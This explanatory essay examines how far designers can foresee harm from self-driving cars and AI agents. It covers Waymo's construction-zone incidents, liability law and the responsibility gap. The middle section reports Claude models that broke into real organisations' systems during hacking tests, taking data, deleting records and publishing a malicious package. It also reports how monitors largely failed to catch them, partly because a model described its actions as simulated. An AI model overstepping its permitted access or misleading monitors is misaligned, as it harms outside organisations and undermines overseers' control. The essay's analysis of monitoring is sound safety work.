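By November the company had known about this kind of hazard for almost seven months. It had also identified two causes of the May incidents: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It apparently did not foresee that its remedy would be inadequate. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles gave the inadequacy of the remedy as a reason for its order, since the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective action.

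The cars were controllable in principle. A car that detects a closure can slow down, and the June software was supposed to make cars slow down for possible closures too. Waymo had also made it easier for remote staff to assist a car in a freeway construction zone. But nothing prompts a car to slow down or request help if it does not recognise the closure. If remote staff took ten seconds to notice and respond, a car at full freeway speed would be 300 metres into the zone. Having a passenger in the car does not necessarily help either. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger in one of the May incidents said that the car went through the cones and then sped up.

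Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how officers on Interstate 280 stopped the car by blocking its path, after which it returned to the line of waiting traffic. They did not need to know anything about its software. The order of November 11 then stopped driverless freeway trips in California, and Potter reports that Waymo also suspended them in its other freeway markets. Freeway tests continued with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway trips, the company has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

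The intervention came in time for the fleet as a whole, since nobody had been hurt on Route 101 when the state acted, but that was partly luck. The order came six days after three cars had driven into an active closure, too late to protect anyone working there at the time. Assuming the incursions were independent, three without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 63% per incursion.

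### Models that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, in environments that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

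| Model | Outcome | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran. | The public repository's own security systems removed the package within an hour. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company, and it took user data and deleted records. | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding. |
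| An internal research model | It broke into an outside company's application. | It recognised that the target was real and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It gained control of an outside system and read one person's private information. | It reached the limit on how much text it could process. |

No monitor or staff member stopped any of these runs, although each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The research model's decision to stop was not dependable either, since it stopped only about 5% of the time when Anthropic reran it from the same point. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. That run eventually ended when it reached the text limit, which nobody had set with such an incident in mind.

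Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that took months to detect. The company began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

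Anthropic had foreseen the general danger, which is why the tests were supposed to be sealed off. It had also seen milder forms of the behaviour before, including recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted limits. Anthropic therefore did not foresee the incidents, but they were foreseeable, since checking the connection before each run would have revealed the error. The company now asks its partners to make this check.

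The models were also much easier to control than a car on a freeway. A test has an obvious safe state, because stopping it harms nobody, and ten hours is more than enough time to stop it, but detection was missing. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

The company later checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

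- The classifiers that protect its released models against misuse would have blocked all three. But they also block legitimate hacking tests, so testers switch them off.
- A monitor that approves or denies each action of a coding agent would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's. That run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise.
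- A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it also read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it saw the actions without the reasoning.
- New monitors that look specifically for models leaving their test environment, and stop them, caught the behaviour reliably.

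The last result is the least informative about future surprises, because Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. The other three had different purposes, and their results range from complete success to almost complete failure. Anthropic's staff also had trouble interpreting the records. In July the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

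### What would show that monitoring suffices

To judge its monitoring, a company could count how many dangerous events the monitoring stopped in time and how many ended for some other reason. Anthropic's monitoring stopped none of its four incidents. A record without accidents is not enough, because it may be due to luck, to outsiders such as the highway patrol, or to an absence of dangerous situations.

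Dangerous events are rare, so companies would also have to test monitoring with simulated ones. A separate team could plant failures in a working system at random times, without telling the people on duty or those who built the monitor what to expect. The failures would have to be harmless, such as an agent trying to delete an unneeded copy of a database. If monitoring stopped all of 300 independent planted failures in time, the company could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures of that kind. The company should report results separately for kinds of failure that the monitor's builders had not foreseen, to show how well monitoring handles them.

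The company also needs to measure how long each response takes, because an average can hide slow responses. Suppose harm follows 10 seconds after a failure, and the response takes 2 seconds in 90% of cases and 32 seconds in the rest. The average is 5 seconds, half the time available, but one failure in ten still causes harm. The slowest responses matter most, so some of the tests should take place at night, during a software update or when several machines fail together.

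These tests would have to continue after release, since a new model may fail in ways that the old monitor does not detect. They could provide strong evidence that monitoring is adequate for a delivery robot or a customer service agent, where missing one failure in a hundred may be tolerable. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, a company might need to show that its monitoring misses fewer than one in a million, which would require catching three million planted failures in a row.

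## How law and incentives affect what designers foresee

Planting failures in a working system costs money, and it may reveal a danger that the company then has to fix. How hard a company looks for dangers depends partly on what it would lose by not looking. Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins for months, but it searched them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Courts and legislators can give companies a reason to search sooner by making them pay for harm from dangers they could have discovered.

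### The price of not looking

Suppose a product has a hidden fault that will cause $10 million of harm. A search would cost $1 million and have a 50% chance of finding the fault, which would cost another $1 million to repair. A company that searches therefore spends an average of $1.5 million on search and repair. The table adds what the company would have to pay victims under three rules.

| The company pays for | Expected cost if it does not search | Expected cost if it searches |
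|---|---|---|
| Only the harm it knew about | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Harm that a reasonable search would have prevented | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| All the harm | $10 million | $6.5 million |

Under the first rule, the company saves money by staying ignorant. The other two rules make the search worth $3.5 million to the company. Making the company pay for all the harm compensates more victims, but it gives the company no stronger reason to do this search.

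In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, American courts roughly follow the second rule. They consider what a defendant knew or should have known at the time (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). This can include what better equipment would have revealed. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs towing the barges had no working receivers. An appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

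A court could expect an AI developer to simulate a release beforehand, now that OpenAI has published a method for doing so. Foreseeability also depends on whether the court considers what experts expected or what a simple test would have shown. The people surveyed about emergent misalignment did not expect it, but a developer could have found it by asking the model questions unrelated to its fine-tuning.

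### The kind of harm and the path to it

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that it was a close enough cause to justify liability (the "proximate cause"), and that there was an injury. Foreseeability can matter for duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause.

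A breach requires the danger to be foreseeable, but not the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both drivers are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, although the second will have to pay far more.

The path matters more for proximate cause. A claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if an unexpected chain of events caused the harm, or if the victim was not among the people foreseeably at risk. But courts are often lenient about the path. In one American case, a collision sent a locomotive round a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable. In a 1963 British case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workers had left open, and an explosion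 burned him. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The rules also vary between American states. According to *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016), courts in many states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause, and instead consider whether the defendant created or increased the risk.

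Where foreseeability does count, the result can depend on how broadly the lawyers describe the harm. The injured person's lawyer will say that everyone knows AI systems make dangerous mistakes, the company's lawyer will say that nobody could have predicted this one, and both may be right.

### When nobody could have predicted the path

Abungu discusses how this would work for AI agents that act with little or no human supervision. In one hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, and a heart patient dies after the agent wrongly gives them a low priority. The developer argues that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

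In some states this defence could end the case before a jury hears it. Courts in Oregon effectively presume a duty of care, and those in Iowa and Nebraska do too unless there are strong policy reasons against it. But New York's courts decide from the facts of each case whether there was a duty, so a judge there might accept the developer's argument and dismiss the claim.

Abungu proposes a simpler test for duty. Courts would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. The patient's family would only have to show that the death resulted from one of these causes. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careful enough and whether the harm was too remote.

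The justification is that developers chose to build systems they cannot predict. They could have used simpler models, such as decision trees, but preferred opaque ones because these are more accurate. In Abungu's view, they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse.

Under the proposal, a developer who could no longer use the defence against duty could still use it against proximate cause, where Abungu recommends no change. More claims would reach a jury, but the proposal would not settle whether the path has to be foreseeable.

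The argument about choice is also weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how to build a capable AI agent out of decision trees. Often the developer can only choose whether to release an opaque agent at all, and a court judging that choice would have to consider what patients would lose if the hospital went without the agent.

The test would also be limited to personal injury. Many AI agents work entirely on computers, where they are more likely to lose money or damage data than to injure someone. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, for example, the harm was mostly of this kind.

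The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that such liability would still help victims get compensation and might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. A better reply is that a company that expects to pay for harm its searches would miss has a reason to take general measures, such as limiting an agent's permissions, which it can do without foreseeing how the agent will fail.

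### Who is able to foresee the harm

The law could also take account of who is best placed to foresee a harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour. We predict what other people will do by imagining their thoughts and intentions, and we tend to do the same with anything that talks like a person. But AI systems can fail in ways that people do not. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine, the model stocked it with tungsten cubes. An image classifier that seemed good at recognising wolves had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it.

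Developers are much better placed to discover such behaviour because they can study their own systems, but Rane thinks they have the least incentive to do so. To change this, Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough tests of how its system behaves. It could also have outsiders test the system on a representative sample of real uses and let them check the data and code. Looking for dangers would then strengthen a developer's position in court.

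Rane understates how much developers already do. Rane writes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. But OpenAI has published its forecasts of misbehaviour, including the ones that were badly wrong, and Anthropic has published an assessment of break-ins by its models. These companies evidently have some reason to look for problems and disclose them. A narrower and more convincing complaint is that companies largely choose what to publish and outsiders can rarely check it against the full data.

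Disclosure also helps only if somebody can act on it. Rane suggests that a maker of driverless cars might reduce its responsibility for accidents by publishing data on how its cars behave around pedestrians, since the data makes the danger more foreseeable. Few pedestrians would read the data, and those who did would still need to cross roads. A regulator, however, could use it to keep the cars off crowded streets. So it would be more reasonable to credit the company for informing the regulator than for warning the public.

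### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers and engineers doubt whether designers are morally responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the best-known argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
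3. Therefore nobody can justly be held responsible for some of its actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that adjusts how it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures them. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not tell it to. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

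Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, divide the moral responsibility gap into a loss of causal control and a loss of knowledge. Designers lose causal control when a system learns to do things they did not build into it, and they lose knowledge when they cannot explain how it gets from an input to an output. Learning after release makes both problems worse. A certifier can examine one aircraft and assume that others of the same type will behave the same way, but examining one learning machine reveals less about the others because each may learn something different.

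*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) compares a driverless car with a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It finds a wider gap for the car, because there may be nobody who can take over from it, whereas a doctor makes the final decision about treatment. But even the doctor's control may weaken if they come to rely too much on the program.

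The argument that designers are responsible for less when they can foresee and control less resembles the argument that they can then achieve less safety. But if the argument about responsibility were right, designers could avoid blame by building systems they did not understand.

The usual reply is that designers are responsible for releasing the system, even if they could not have foreseen its particular actions. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame for the harm it does, even without knowing whom it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this, accepting in a footnote that the manufacturer of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. Porter and colleagues add that ignorance is no excuse if it comes from not taking enough care to find out.

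Matthias also considers statistical predictions useless here, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But a manufacturer deciding whether to sell thousands of lifts needs to know how often they fail, and can be blamed for not finding out.

This reply closes the gap only when the release was unreasonable. Suppose a driverless car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, and its maker has tested it thoroughly. Releasing it may well be right, in which case someone it injures may have nobody to blame but still need money for medical treatment. One solution is to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring proof that they were careless.

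### Learning after sale in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, takes this approach and covers software as well as physical products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

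Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer must pay if the defect kills or injures someone, damages property that is not used exclusively for work, or destroys data that is not used for work. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

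The manufacturer also remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply software updates counts as control. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So if the maker of the robot dog could still update its software, it could not avoid paying for the child's injury just because the dog learned to gallop after leaving the factory. The directive therefore requires manufacturers to plan for learning after sale, which Matthias treats as a reason to excuse them.

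Manufacturers have a defence based on foreseeability if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time. The defence does not cover defects that the company merely failed to foresee. Knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product appears to count too. If so, a company that can still send out updates has a reason to keep up with research on how its product might fail.

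Companies also have less to gain by hiding what they know. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product is defective. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose. In that case, the claimant may be helped by a separate rule, under which the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

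One detail of the directive may discourage foresight. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as if they had made it. But unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change in what the product does counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to leave likely changes out of the assessment.

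### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The directive applies after somebody has suffered harm, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to assess risks beforehand. They must consider the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

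Misuse in this sense includes honest mistakes. If the makers of the sepsis program intend doctors to check every recommendation, they also have to consider what happens when busy doctors stop checking. Burton and colleagues give such over-reliance as an example of foreseeable misuse. The provider has to anticipate the mistake, but not which doctor will make it. The definition does not specify what counts as "reasonably" foreseeable, so it is unclear how much effort a provider has to put into thinking of possible misuses.

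The liability directive also covers some misuse. Its list of what courts must consider mentions only reasonably foreseeable use, but under recital 31, in the directive's introduction, such use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The original proposal had included "use and misuse" in the list, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education. The Portuguese law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into other products. A manufacturer of medical devices that contain AI will therefore be subject to the new liability rules about 20 months before it has to assess misuse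 under the AI Act.

### Whether liability produces foresight or fewer records

A company that fears being sued may look harder for dangers, but it may also stop writing down what it finds. Or it may protect itself by listing every hazard it can think of without controlling any of them. Counting its tests or documents would not show which of these it had done.

Researchers could check whether a company is recording less by comparing its files with records kept by outsiders, such as police and hospitals. Suppose outsiders record 100 accidents involving a company's delivery robots, and the company's files include 80 of them. If the files include only 50 of the next 100 after a new liability law takes effect, the company is probably keeping worse records.

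Foresight is harder to measure. The rate of harm from hazards the company had not listed beforehand is a better measure than the number of accidents with listed causes. A company that foresees a hazard and controls it prevents those accidents, so the ones that still happen will mostly have causes it missed. Each company could deposit a dated list of hazards with a regulator before release, along with the precaution it had taken against each. If harm from unlisted hazards then fell from 10 to 5 cases per million hours, the company would probably have become better at finding hazards. But if harm from listed hazards fell similarly, the company might only have made its robots slower.

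Researchers could use the start of the new European rules to try this, following similar products inside and outside the European Union for several years. They should choose companies that sell in only one of the two markets, since a company that sells in both would probably make the same changes in both. If harm from unlisted hazards fell faster in Europe, the hazard lists did not simply grow longer, and companies' files still included as many of the accidents known to outsiders, that would be good evidence that liability had led companies to foresee more. If the rate of harm stayed the same while the files became less complete, the main effect would have been that companies wrote less down.
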